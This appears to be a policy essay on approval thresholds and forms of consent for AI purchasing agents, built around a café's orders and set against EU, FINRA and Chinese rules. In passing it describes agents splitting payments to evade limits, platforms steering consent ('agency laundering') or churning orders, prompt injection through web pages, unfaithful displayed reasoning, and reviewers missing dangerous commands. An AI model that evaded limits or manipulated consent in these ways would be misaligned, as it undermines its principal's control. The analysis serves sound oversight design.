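These grounds overlap, and the second, taken literally, would require approval for every payment, including the one for Monday's milk. But IMDA presents them as possibilities, and elsewhere describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval. The unusual-behaviour ground is the most useful addition to the Chinese scheme. It depends on the circumstances of an order as well as its type, so the agent might be able to order cups without approval one week and need the owner's approval the next.

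### Money and reversibility

A spending limit is the easiest test to enforce, because a payment card can apply it. But it misses harm that isn't reflected in the price. Suppose a thief posing as the dairy emails the agent a new bank account number, and the agent updates the supplier's record. The change costs nothing, so the limit doesn't apply, but every later payment goes to the thief. The limit also misses a free trial that becomes a €90 monthly subscription, because signing up costs nothing. And it stops harmless orders. If the café buys €600 of coffee from its roaster every month, a €500 limit sends the owner a request each month, which they will soon approve without reading.

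The changed bank details would pass a simple reversibility test too, since anyone can change them back, but money sent using those details is much harder to recover. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does, so an inspector has to look at what an action sets off as well as the action itself.

Even a true right to cancel helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If a wholesaler accepts cancellations until six in the evening, an owner who first looks at her orders at seven is too late. Many irreversible actions are also trivial. A carton of milk can't be returned once it has been opened, but no owner wants to be asked for approval each time a barista opens one.

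### Outsiders and sensitive data

Suppose the usual oat drink is out of stock and the agent orders another brand, made in a factory that also handles nuts. Neither of the tests above would stop the order, because the price is the same and the café could return the cartons, but a customer with a nut allergy could end up in hospital. An outsider test works well here because the owner knows what her menu promises and has good reason to refuse the substitute.

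Requiring approval for every decision that affects an outsider would cover too much, since every purchase affects someone outside the café, such as the dairy that didn't get the order. The test needs to be narrowed to something like serious effects on health, legal rights or livelihood. The person approving may also be the wrong one to protect the outsider. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters and hiring managers make those decisions, although a mistake would harm the applicant. A recruiter may well notice that the software has misread an unusual career, but she is less likely to correct a bias that she shares. Where the principal gains from the harm, as colluding sellers do, the law needs to prohibit the conduct or give the outsider a right, rather than rely on the principal's approval.

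Requiring an agent to ask before it opens any sensitive data would address a problem Meng describes, in which a user gives an agent broad access to a computer without clear instructions and the agent reads private documents and security keys. But the café's agent has to read bank statements every week to see which invoices the café has paid, and if it asked each time, the owner would get into the habit of approving requests automatically.

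It is usually better to require approval before an agent sends data out. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works roughly this way by default. It can read files freely but needs approval to make network requests. However, individually harmless disclosures can add up. One order reveals too little to a wholesaler to justify asking for approval, but a year of orders shows how busy the café is and how much it depends on that wholesaler, which could help the wholesaler negotiate prices.

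Sometimes the agent doesn't need the data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company also described by IMDA, runs its payroll with an agent that never sees employees' salaries or bank details. Secure hardware does the sensitive calculations, and the agent sees only a reference code for each employee. Because the agent has no salary figures, nobody needs to approve their disclosure.

### Legal commitments

Valente puts "binding contractual commitments" in the non-delegable core. Each order of milk is a binding contract, so the rule would forbid an agent from doing the café's shopping. A two-year coffee contract worries the owner because of its length, and perhaps because of a minimum quantity, an exclusivity clause or a penalty for leaving early. A usable test would list such terms, so that a one-off purchase at a stated price would not need approval.

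The list would still miss commitments that arise when the agent does nothing. Suppose the coffee contract renews for two years unless the café gives notice by 30 September. If the agent does nothing, the owner has no action to approve, and on 1 October the café owes two more years of purchases. The remedy is to treat a notice deadline as a decision, so that the agent has to bring the renewal to the owner in early September, while she can still look for another roaster.

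An agent's messages can also harm its principal. If a delivery of pastries arrives damaged and the agent writes to the baker that everything was fine, it may have undermined the café's claim even though it signed nothing. IMDA's category of actions that may trigger liability would cover this message, but it would also cover so many ordinary emails that a platform would need examples to apply it consistently.

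### The agent's own uncertainty

Letting an agent ask when it is unsure can help with ambiguous instructions, but it does not catch decisions where the agent is confidently wrong. The agent that holds the relevant facts may be the first to notice an ambiguity, and IMDA recommends prompting agents to summarise their understanding and request clarification before they proceed. But if the stock database wrongly shows no paper cups, the agent will order cups without doubting that they are needed. The owner cannot check the agent's confidence by reading its reasoning either, since IMDA warns that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what it did.

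A good second test is whether the platform finds a decision unusual, whether or not the agent has doubts about it. The platform can compare each order with the café's past orders, and the Stockholm agent's rubber gloves would have stood out. CodeBuddy combines stored permission with a similar check. If a developer has already approved a type of command for fetching documentation, but a similar command also writes an unexpected file, the system can require fresh approval.

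Comparing orders with past ones also has weaknesses. A new café has no past orders, so the platform would have to borrow figures from similar businesses. Gradual change can escape notice. If each weekly order is 5% larger than the one before, no order looks unusual compared with the previous week's, yet after 20 weeks orders are more than two and a half times their original size. The platform should compare orders with a fixed baseline as well as with last week's.

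### The platform's conflict of interest

Unlike the tests so far, which concern the action itself, a conflict of interest concerns the party that chose the action. Desai and Riedl give the example of Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales. They also discuss an example from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. They argue that if such a model acted as a shopping agent, it would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it, not of the shopper. The shopper might miss a better deal even while finding the model helpful.

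The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* offer legislators model rules for this situation, but are not binding by themselves. According to the institute's summary of a launch event, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 12 deals with potential conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires suppliers of digital assistants to warn users about problematic trading partners that the suppliers become aware of. At that event, Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but cautioned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

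The rules cover consumer contracts, so they would protect the café owner when she buys a sofa for her home but not when she buys milk for the café. This seems odd, because a sole trader may know no more than a consumer about how a platform ranks suppliers. The European Law Institute's follow-up project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, also covers contracts between businesses and runs until March 2027.

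Suppose the owner had to approve any choice in which the platform had a financial interest. If every wholesaler on the platform pays it a commission, she would have to approve every order. The rule works better if only one wholesaler pays, but the platform still writes the approval request and can influence her answer. Valente calls the worst form of this influence "agency laundering", in which the user formally authorises a decision, but the wording, options or timing have made refusal so awkward that the agent has in effect decided.

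Disclosure helps the café's owner if it gives her something to compare. *Who Does Your AI Work For? (2026)* proposes that conversational agents owe their users duties like those of a trustee or lawyer. It would require an agent to disclose any conflict of interest, and would let it withhold an answer if the conflict were harmful enough. A bare statement that "we may earn commission" is nearly useless to the owner, but an approval request that gives the recommended supplier's price, the platform's commission and the cheapest comparable offer would let her judge in a few seconds. A rule could also require equal commissions from all suppliers, which would remove much of the platform's reason to steer her towards particular ones and would not need her approval.

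A warning under a rule like Article 15 works differently. If the platform learns that a wholesaler has failed to deliver to three other cafés, it should ask the owner before placing even a €40 order with that wholesaler, because the owner is now much more likely to refuse it.

### Splitting payments

An agent can get around any limit on single payments by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. Suppose the café's agent needs approval above €500 and has decided to buy €1,800 of paper cups. It can place four orders of €450 without asking for approval. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, if the card declined one large order and it looked for another way to complete the task. A platform paid per order would have little reason to stop it.

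A cumulative limit caps total spending over a period, to one supplier or for one purpose. With a limit of €700 a week for cups, the second €450 order would need approval. The human resources director sets such a limit for Terminal 3's payroll agent before each monthly run. The combined bank transfer may not exceed base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything above that, so the agent could not get around the limit by splitting the transfer.

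European payment law offers a model for setting approval thresholds. Strong customer authentication requires a payer to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Article 16 of the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 exempts remote payments of up to €30, but caps the exempt payments allowed between authentications at either €100 in total or five in a row. A €300 purchase split into ten payments of €30 would therefore trigger at least one check, whichever limit the payment provider uses. The Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in 2023, so a platform should check whether these 2018 amounts still apply before relying on them.

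The café could copy the design but not the amounts, because a €30 limit would interrupt nearly every delivery. Authentication also confirms the payer's identity but cannot confirm that she wants 6,000 napkins.

Cumulative limits have loopholes too. With a limit of €2,000 per calendar month, an agent could spend €4,000 in two days, half on 31 May and half on 1 June. A limit on spending in any 30-day period prevents this. If the café has two payment cards or two agents, the limit has to apply to their combined spending. Ordinary spending can also use up a shared budget. An agent that buys too many cups on the 3rd may be unable to buy milk on the 26th. Separate budgets for perishable food and everything else would reduce that problem, but the owner would have more settings to maintain.

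Changes other than spending can also add up. Over a year, the agent might replace all of the café's suppliers through small orders that each stay below the threshold. Valente proposes that companies report an index of how far decisions have shifted from users to agents over time, because many small actions can have a large combined effect without any of them raising an alert. For a café, a quarterly list of what the agent has changed would probably be enough.

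### When a question is worth its cost

Each of these tests stands in for something else: how likely the owner is to object, how much she would lose, and whether asking her would help. Writing those quantities down gives a rule for when to ask. Let

- *p* be the chance that the action is one the principal would refuse if she understood it,
- *d* the chance that she catches such an action when asked,
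- *L* the loss if it goes ahead,
- *r* the share of that loss she can recover afterwards, and
- *c* the cost of asking her.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). If it asks, the owner stops a share *d* of the bad actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* × (1 − *r*), but she also pays *c* in time. The difference between the two losses is what asking saves. The agent should therefore ask when

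*p* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

and the break-even loss, above which a question is worthwhile, is *c* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*)).

Suppose the owner would refuse one action in a hundred, so *p* is 1%. She can recover nothing, so *r* is 0. Reading a request takes her 30 seconds, and her time is worth €40 an hour, which makes *c* about €0.33. The break-even loss then depends on how well she reads:

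| Chance that she catches a bad action (*d*) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | about €37 |
| 13.6% | about €245 |
| 5% | about €667 |

The inputs are illustrative. The two low catch rates come from research on people approving software commands, not purchases, and an owner who knows her storeroom may do much better.

If the owner misses most mistakes, then under the rule the agent should ask for approval less often, and only about larger losses. This holds even though someone worried about an agent will be tempted to require more approvals, and it matters more than the exact sums. Smaller losses still need some other restraint, such as a tighter budget.

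*L* is also the loss, not the price. If the café orders €300 worth of extra cups, it will use them eventually, so the loss may be €20 of storage and some annoyance. Changing the bank details costs nothing, but the loss is every payment made until someone notices.

Suppose a wrong €80 milk order would waste €40, and the café can usually recover half of that by cancelling. If there is a 1% chance that the owner would refuse the order (*p*) and she catches 90% of bad orders (*d*), asking her saves €0.18 on average but costs €0.33, so the agent should buy the milk without asking. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she would refuse a two-year coffee contract, with a possible loss of €3,000, none of it recoverable. Even if she catches only 13.6% of bad contracts, asking saves about €41 on average. That would pay for an hour of her time, and she would presumably catch a larger share of bad contracts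 if she spent an hour on each instead of 30 seconds.

By the same formula, warnings and unusual orders deserve attention because both raise *p*. If a warning about a wholesaler raises *p* from 1% to 20%, the attentive owner's break-even loss drops from €37 to under €2.

The agent should apply the rule to the whole series of orders that depends on one assumption, and ask about that assumption once, because small losses add up when a mistake is repeated. A faulty stock reading might waste €30 of bread a day, which is below the lowest break-even figure in the table. If nobody notices for a month, the loss is €900, enough to justify a question at a catch rate of 5%.

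### What the formula leaves out

The owner may also refuse a good action. If *f* is the chance that she refuses any given good action and *B* is the benefit lost, asking costs a further (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*. With a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal and a €10 benefit, this adds about €0.20 to the cost of each question and raises the attentive owner's break-even loss from €37 to about €59. Waiting for her answer also has a cost, which may exceed the cost of her time if the milk runs out before she replies.

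Harm to outsiders is a more serious omission, and adding it to *L* doesn't fully solve the problem, because the formula counts only actions that the principal would refuse. If a purchase benefits the café but harms a neighbour, and the owner would approve it, *p* is zero. By the formula, asking her isn't worthwhile, however large the neighbour's loss. That is correct, since asking her wouldn't protect anyone, but it is a poor reason to let the purchase go ahead.

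The formula also treats *d* as fixed, although people who receive more requests tend to read each one less carefully. Lowering the threshold may therefore reduce the catch rate for the large contracts too.

Nobody knows *p* and *d* precisely for a particular café, but if the owner's refusals are justified, the platform can estimate *p* × *d* from the share of requests she refuses. If she refuses one request in 200, the break-even loss is about €67, again assuming nothing is recoverable. A refusal rate near zero may mean that the agent makes very few mistakes or that the owner has stopped reading the requests, which is why IMDA suggests monitoring for low rates as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. In either case, she is stopping very few orders. Someone has to check a sample of the orders she approved to find out which explanation is right.

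## Forms of approval: confirmation, objection and standing mandates

An approval threshold determines when the agent needs the owner's consent, but not how she gives it. She might press a button, sign a general permission in advance, or leave a message unanswered. A platform could treat any of these as consent, though they are very different evidence of what she wanted.

For example, at nine on a Monday morning in June, the café's usual roaster reports a broken machine and cancels deliveries for two weeks. The café uses two kilos of beans a day and will run out on Wednesday evening. The agent finds a roaster the café has never used, which offers 24 kilos for €480, €48 more than usual. The new roaster will deliver on Wednesday if it receives the order by four in the afternoon. The owner is serving customers until three.

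### Confirming a single action

Under a confirmation model, the agent prepares the order and sends nothing until the owner says yes. No other form gives better evidence of her will, because her answer concerns this order on this day. But the answer covers only what she could see when she gave it. A message reading "Approve purchase of €480?" would prove that she agreed to spend €480 and very little else. A valid request for the beans would have to show her:

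- The action, which is a single purchase of 24 kilos of espresso beans.
- The counterparty, including the fact that the café has never bought from this roaster.
- The price, when it falls due, and the €432 she would normally pay.
- The consequences, such as whether she can return unopened bags, and when the coffee runs out if she refuses.
- The alternatives, perhaps 12 kilos for €240 or a wholesaler's blend for €384, with any commission the platform earns on each.

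The platform should also keep a copy of the request as she saw it, since a log entry reading "approved, 15:04" would not show what she had approved if a dispute arose three months later. The record should show who answered, because a barista could have pressed the button on a tablet behind the counter. If the roaster raises the price to €510 before the order goes out, the agent needs to ask her again.

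When consumers buy online, Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive already requires them to "explicitly acknowledge" the duty to pay, typically by pressing a button. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unclear whether an agent can do this on the consumer's behalf or whether a human must confirm separately. If only a human can do it, consumers will have to confirm every purchase, even under a carefully written standing mandate. Some agents also order through a direct software connection, which has no button. Busch would keep the rule's purpose, genuine consent to a payment, but define it without reference to a screen.

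Britain has a similar rule. *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that the rule binds the shop and not the company providing the agent, although the shop has no influence over the agent's design. CMS advises agent providers to show consumers the information the shop must give and to ask them to confirm the purchase.

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. If adopted, it would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the Act tackles, but objects that the package leaves too much responsibility with users. Like the Model Rules, the Act would not cover the café's own purchases.

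### Approving a plan

The agent can also ask for approval of several steps at once. Its plan might be to order 24 kilos now, order 12 more in two weeks if the machine is still broken, and return to the usual roaster as soon as that roaster can deliver. The owner then learns things she wouldn't learn from separate requests, for instance that she might spend €720 in total and that the change of roaster is temporary.

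The later steps depend on facts that nobody knows on Monday. By the second order, the new roaster may have raised its prices, or customers may have complained about the coffee. She agreed to the plan as it stood when she read it, so her approval should cover only the steps in that plan, up to a stated price and date. A new supplier or an extra step should need a new approval.

*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents consent to, draws on its author's experience of building a similar safeguard for a technology company's terms of service. If a user had not accepted the current version, the system blocked the session and showed the new terms. A platform could number the versions of a plan in the same way. It would need some tolerance, perhaps 5% on price, so that the agent did not ask again whenever the delivery cost changed by a few cents. How often people refuse plans, compared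 with single actions, would have to be measured.

### Objection models and the meaning of silence

In an objection model, the agent announces what it will do and proceeds unless the principal objects in time. For example, it might tell the café owner at five past nine that it will order the beans at half past three, and if she agrees, she doesn't need to do anything.

Article 6 of the European Law Institute's Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts accepts objection as a way to keep consumers in control. According to the Institute's summary, suppliers of digital assistants must provide either a confirmation model or an objection model, or else allow consumers to opt out entirely. Most suppliers would presumably choose objection because it interrupts fewer purchases. How well it protects consumers then depends on how much notice they get, since a system that warns them five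 minutes before an order and one that warns them six hours before both count as objection models.

Silence is weak evidence of approval because it has many possible causes. The owner may have read the notice and agreed, read it without understanding it, been too busy to read it, or missed it because it went to a spam folder. DECO, a Portuguese consumer organisation, says in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that consumers often don't know that an automated contract exists, and that default settings may have steered them into it. DECO wants explicit consent mechanisms suited to digital environments.

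A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Keep *p*, the share of orders the owner would refuse, and *d*, her catch rate, from the earlier formula, and let *v* be the chance that she sees the message in time. The share of all orders that are unwanted and still go out is

- *p* × (1 − *v* × *d*) under an objection model, and
- *p* × *v* × (1 − *d*) under confirmation.

Suppose she would refuse 10 orders in 100 and sees 60% of messages in time. The figures are invented except for the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from the research on software commands cited earlier.

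| Out of 100 orders | Objection model | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted orders that go out if she catches 90% of those she reads about | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Unwanted orders that go out if she catches 13.6% | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Wanted orders that miss their deadline | 0 | 36 |

Confirmation lets through far fewer mistakes but holds up more than a third of the orders she wanted. When she reads carelessly, most of the mistakes it stops are in requests she never answered. Even when she reads carefully, about 95 orders go out under the objection model because she did not reply. She had not seen the notice for 40 of them, but the platform's record looks the same for all of them.

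### What adequate notice could look like

American brokerage rules include an objection model with detailed notice requirements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, generally requires written authority before a broker trades at its own discretion. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* makes an exception for "negative response letters", which let a firm move customers from one money market fund (a low-risk fund that investors use much like cash) to another unless they object.

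A firm may use the letters only for bulk exchanges at the funds' net asset value, and only in three situations, one of which is a merger of funds. Each letter must compare the funds' fees in a table, describe their investment objectives side by side, and come with a prospectus for the new fund. The firm must then wait at least 30 days after posting the letter before it treats silence as consent. Silence is enough here because the customer swaps one cash-like holding for another at its current value, can see how the two differ, and has a month to respond.

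A month's notice would be too long for a milk order, but it would suit the renewal of a two-year coffee contract. For the beans, the owner needs the same information as in a confirmation request, sent through a channel she uses, with a deadline after the time she normally checks her phone. A deadline of half past three gives her half an hour at the end of her shift. She should be able to object with one tap. If the message fails to arrive, the platform should not treat her silence as an answer.

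Rules this detailed face the objection about rigidity that the Commission official Staudenmayer raised at the launch of the Model Rules. In the discussion afterwards, Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the reporters who led the drafting, stressed the rules' focus on transparency, accountability and strong consumer safeguards. According to the European Law Institute, she was also open to using them as a basis for model contract terms. That partly answers the objection, since companies can adapt contract terms more easily than a statute, but it doesn't help if a legislature enacts the rules as they stand. *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2025), by another of the reporters, defends the rules as innovative and as a template for British consumer law. The European Law Institute describes the obligations as scaled to the size of the business.

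Staudenmayer's general warning about rigidity does not fit Article 6 well, because a supplier can choose between confirmation, objection and an opt-out. The risk would arise if a legislator fixed one notice period for every purchase, whether milk or a two-year contract.

### Standing mandates and the broker's written authority

A standing mandate is permission that the principal gives once, in advance, for a class of actions within limits. Suppose that in January the owner allowed the agent to buy coffee from any roaster for up to €500 an order and €1,500 in any 30 days. The agent could then order the beans at five past nine without contacting her. Her signature proves that she accepted those limits in January, but we can only infer from it that she wants €480 of beans from an unfamiliar roaster in June. The inference is weaker the older and broader the mandate is.

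Investors have given brokers this kind of permission for decades through discretionary accounts, in which the broker decides what to buy and sell without asking the customer about each trade. Under FINRA's Rule 3260, the customer must first authorise "a stated individual or individuals" in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. Since May 2019 customers have been able to sign electronically, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-13* (2019) announced.

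Even with the customer's written authority, the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the accounts at frequent intervals. It may not make trades that are excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account. This ban matters because a broker paid by commission gains from trading too often, even when each trade is within the authority the customer gave.

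A purchasing platform paid per order has the same incentive. The January mandate would let it split a month's coffee into fifteen small deliveries and collect fifteen fees. A similar ban would oblige the platform to judge orders against what the café needs, and the order for 6,000 napkins in Stockholm would have been hard to defend. A requirement that someone at the platform approve every order would be much harder to copy. A platform serving thousands of cafés would automate the check, leaving the owner to rely on one of its programs to supervise another.

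Rule 3260 also separates narrow instructions from broad ones. If a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker may choose the time and price without written authority. That freedom ends with the business day unless the customer signs and dates a contrary instruction, though some institutional orders are exempt. In the café, "get 24 kilos from our usual roaster today at the best price you can" would be a narrow instruction. "Keep us in coffee" would need a written mandate because it leaves the supplier and quantity open. The expiry rule is worth copying too, because forgetting a mandate that lapses after a season unless renewed would only inconvenience the owner, while forgetting one that runs until she cancels it could cost her money.

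It is less clear whom an agent's mandate should name. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice* on an earlier draft of the rule describes a requirement to date the authorisation and give it to a named natural person. The current rule still requires the authorisation to go to a stated individual, on the sensible assumption that customers trust a particular broker. A platform can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the new model may make quite different purchases under the same name. If the owner had to sign again after every update, signing would soon become a formality. It seems better to notify her of a new model and require a new signature only when the agent gains new tools or wider authority.

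Busch, who was also a reporter for the Model Rules, argues that agents acting within pre-set limits need stronger design requirements, because no human checks the final purchase. He suggests that the law might add "circuit-breakers" to these standing permissions, requiring renewed human confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

### Signed payment mandates

A broker's firm keeps the customer's authorisation on file, but an AI agent deals with wholesalers and payment companies that have never met the owner and can't look in the platform's files. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists authenticating an agent's permission to act for a particular consumer as one of the unsolved problems in agent shopping.

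A digitally signed mandate is one answer. It works roughly like this:

1. The owner sets the limits on her phone, which signs them with a secret key that only the phone holds.
2. The agent attaches the signed mandate to each order.
3. The wholesaler or payment company uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed €500 to €5,000, the check fails.
4. It compares the order with the limits and accepts it, rejects it or refers it to the owner.
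5. If she withdraws the mandate, later checks fail.

She can sign a particular basket of goods, which amounts to confirmation, or a set of limits, which makes a standing mandate.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this type for organisations that deal with customers' agents. The organisation would register each agent and check its requests against the customer's mandate at the moment of decision. It would deny a request outside the mandate or refer it to the customer. If the customer withdrew her authority, the agent's credential would stop working without her having to contact a support desk. She would also get a verifiable record of what the agent did in her name. Busch would go further and make consent a compulsory part of the technical standards that agents use to trade, such as the Agent Payment Protocol (AP2).

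The signature proves that someone with the owner's phone accepted these terms, but not that she understood them. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, relays a warning from the law firm Sheppard Mullin that a compromised agent could follow its rules and still buy things the user never intended, because someone had tampered with the rules. A signature would expose any tampering that happened after she signed, but it would not help if a fraudster had tricked her into signing, or if hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to make a bad purchase within her limits.

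Showing the mandate to the seller also has a drawback, because a roaster who can see that the agent may spend €500 has little reason to offer the beans for €480. It would be safer for the payment company to check the limits and tell the roaster only whether the order passes.

Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that China's state-backed payment association issued its first guidelines for payments by AI agents on 24 August, under the guidance of the central bank. The guidelines introduce a "know your agent" mechanism, whose name recalls the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. They aim to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions as agents take over everyday tasks like booking flights and ordering food. Identifying the agent would help a roaster turn away an impostor, but the roaster would also need a mandate showing that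 the owner agreed to let that agent buy coffee.

### Reviewing orders afterwards

Some platforms may offer a weekly list of completed orders as a form of control. This is batch review, not approval, because approval comes before the action. If the owner opens the list on Sunday, the record shows that she learned the agent had bought beans six days earlier, and if she doesn't open it, the record shows only that the platform sent it.

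Review is still worthwhile because she can return unopened bags, lower a limit or tell the agent to avoid a supplier. FINRA requires both frequent reviews and the customer's written authority. A useful list would also cover what the agent accepted. According to *Anumati*, a principal should at least be able to determine which policies the agent agreed to, which clauses it evaluated at each action and what reasoning it applied. For example, the new roaster's terms might include a minimum order for the next three months, which a line reading "coffee, €480" would not show.

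### The coffee order under each form

| Form | When the order goes out | What protects the owner | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Soon after three, or too late if she answers after four | She can refuse or ask for less | She agreed to this order |
| Plan approval | Soon after three, with no further question about the second order | She can judge the total and the later steps | She agreed to these steps on Monday |
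| Objection by 15:30 | 15:30, unless she objects | Half an hour between her shift and the deadline | The platform sent a notice and received no objection |
| Standing mandate | 9:05 | The limits she set | She accepted those limits in January |
| Batch review on Sunday | 9:05 | Returns, and tighter limits next time | At most, that she saw the order after it went out |

For a repeat order from the usual roaster, the standing mandate would make sense, because the owner has in effect already made this decision many times. This order is with a new supplier, and the agent has time to ask her because the deadline is seven hours away. The risk is that she doesn't check her phone until five, after the deadline has passed, and the café has no coffee on Thursday.

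The platform can reduce that danger by choosing carefully what happens if she doesn't answer. At half past three the agent could order six kilos for €120, enough for three days, if her mandate allows small first orders from new suppliers. She could then taste the coffee on Wednesday before deciding about the other eighteen kilos.

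## How well human approval works

A confirmation request protects the café owner only if she reads it and notices when something is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether people do comes from programming, where AI agents are most common. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users for approval by default and replaced those requests with an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a large experiment comparing the check with human reviewers.

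### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

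Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve their command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

Testers also refused less often as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention from being asked too often. But fatigue can't explain why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, may be part of the reason. A platform can reduce fatigue by asking the café owner less often, but that may not help if she trusts the agent too much from the first request.

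### What users do in their own projects

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are for routine commands. They reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. A plan covers a whole task and usually comes before the work starts, so users may reject one because they have thought of a better approach. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

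Many users have turned off some approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users, who run the program by typing in a terminal, had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which could delete files or send data anywhere. The café owner would give similar permission if she let the agent place any order through the wholesaler's website. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission requests switched off entirely.

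*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that human review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only problems, they cannot show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

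Anthropic also examined harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 means something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check.

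### Weaknesses of the evidence

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the agent. The same article reports that business customers who adopt the check complete about 25% more code contributions. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but Anthropic commissioned the experiment and chose what to publish.

The testers also had little to lose, so in a paid exercise in a test environment they may have approved commands that they would refuse on their own computers. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the 13.6% applies in other settings. The decline during sessions may partly reflect differences between testers who reached 50 requests and those who didn't.

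The comparison of real sessions is weaker. It covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users were not randomly assigned to a form of review. Anthropic advises users to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers rely on. If they do, manual approval covers more of the dangerous work, and more serious harm would occur there even if people reviewed as well as the check. The grading model may also make the same mistakes as the check. If both misclassify a deletion as something the user asked for, the check lets it through and the grader doesn't count it as unintended.

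The experiment is still good evidence that people who see a long run of harmless technical requests will miss most of the dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence of how a café owner would react to a strange coffee order.

### Experiments with other kinds of request

One independent experiment is closer to the café's situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, purchases and an airport trip. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

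In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests in office tasks. Those who saw ordinary approval requests refused 45% of the unsafe ones.

Both experiments used few requests, which concerned everyday matters, and a large share were bad (seven out of 18 for Yan and half for Hossain and colleagues). A reviewer who often meets bad requests has reason to stay alert. The café owner might see one bad order in a hundred, so these experiments probably overstate the share of bad orders she would catch. If the agent became more reliable, she might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

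Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been genuine choices. Of 34 participants who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Whether a lounge pass is worth $25 also depends on the traveller, whereas almost anyone would call a command that wipes a disk dangerous.

People can also be confident in a poor review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden fault. They often missed the fault because they ran general checks that could not reveal it, yet they felt very sure of their work. When a test visibly failed, they readily found the fault. The owner may get no warning like a failed test, because an order for ten times too many napkins looks as normal on the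 screen as a correct one.

Experts can also defer to an agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. The specialists faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent wasn't an error, but 77% repeated its arguments when they later justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. These findings, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, make the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring. If a purchasing platform drafts a plan around one of two reasonable suppliers, the owner may adopt the platform's preference and remember it as her own.

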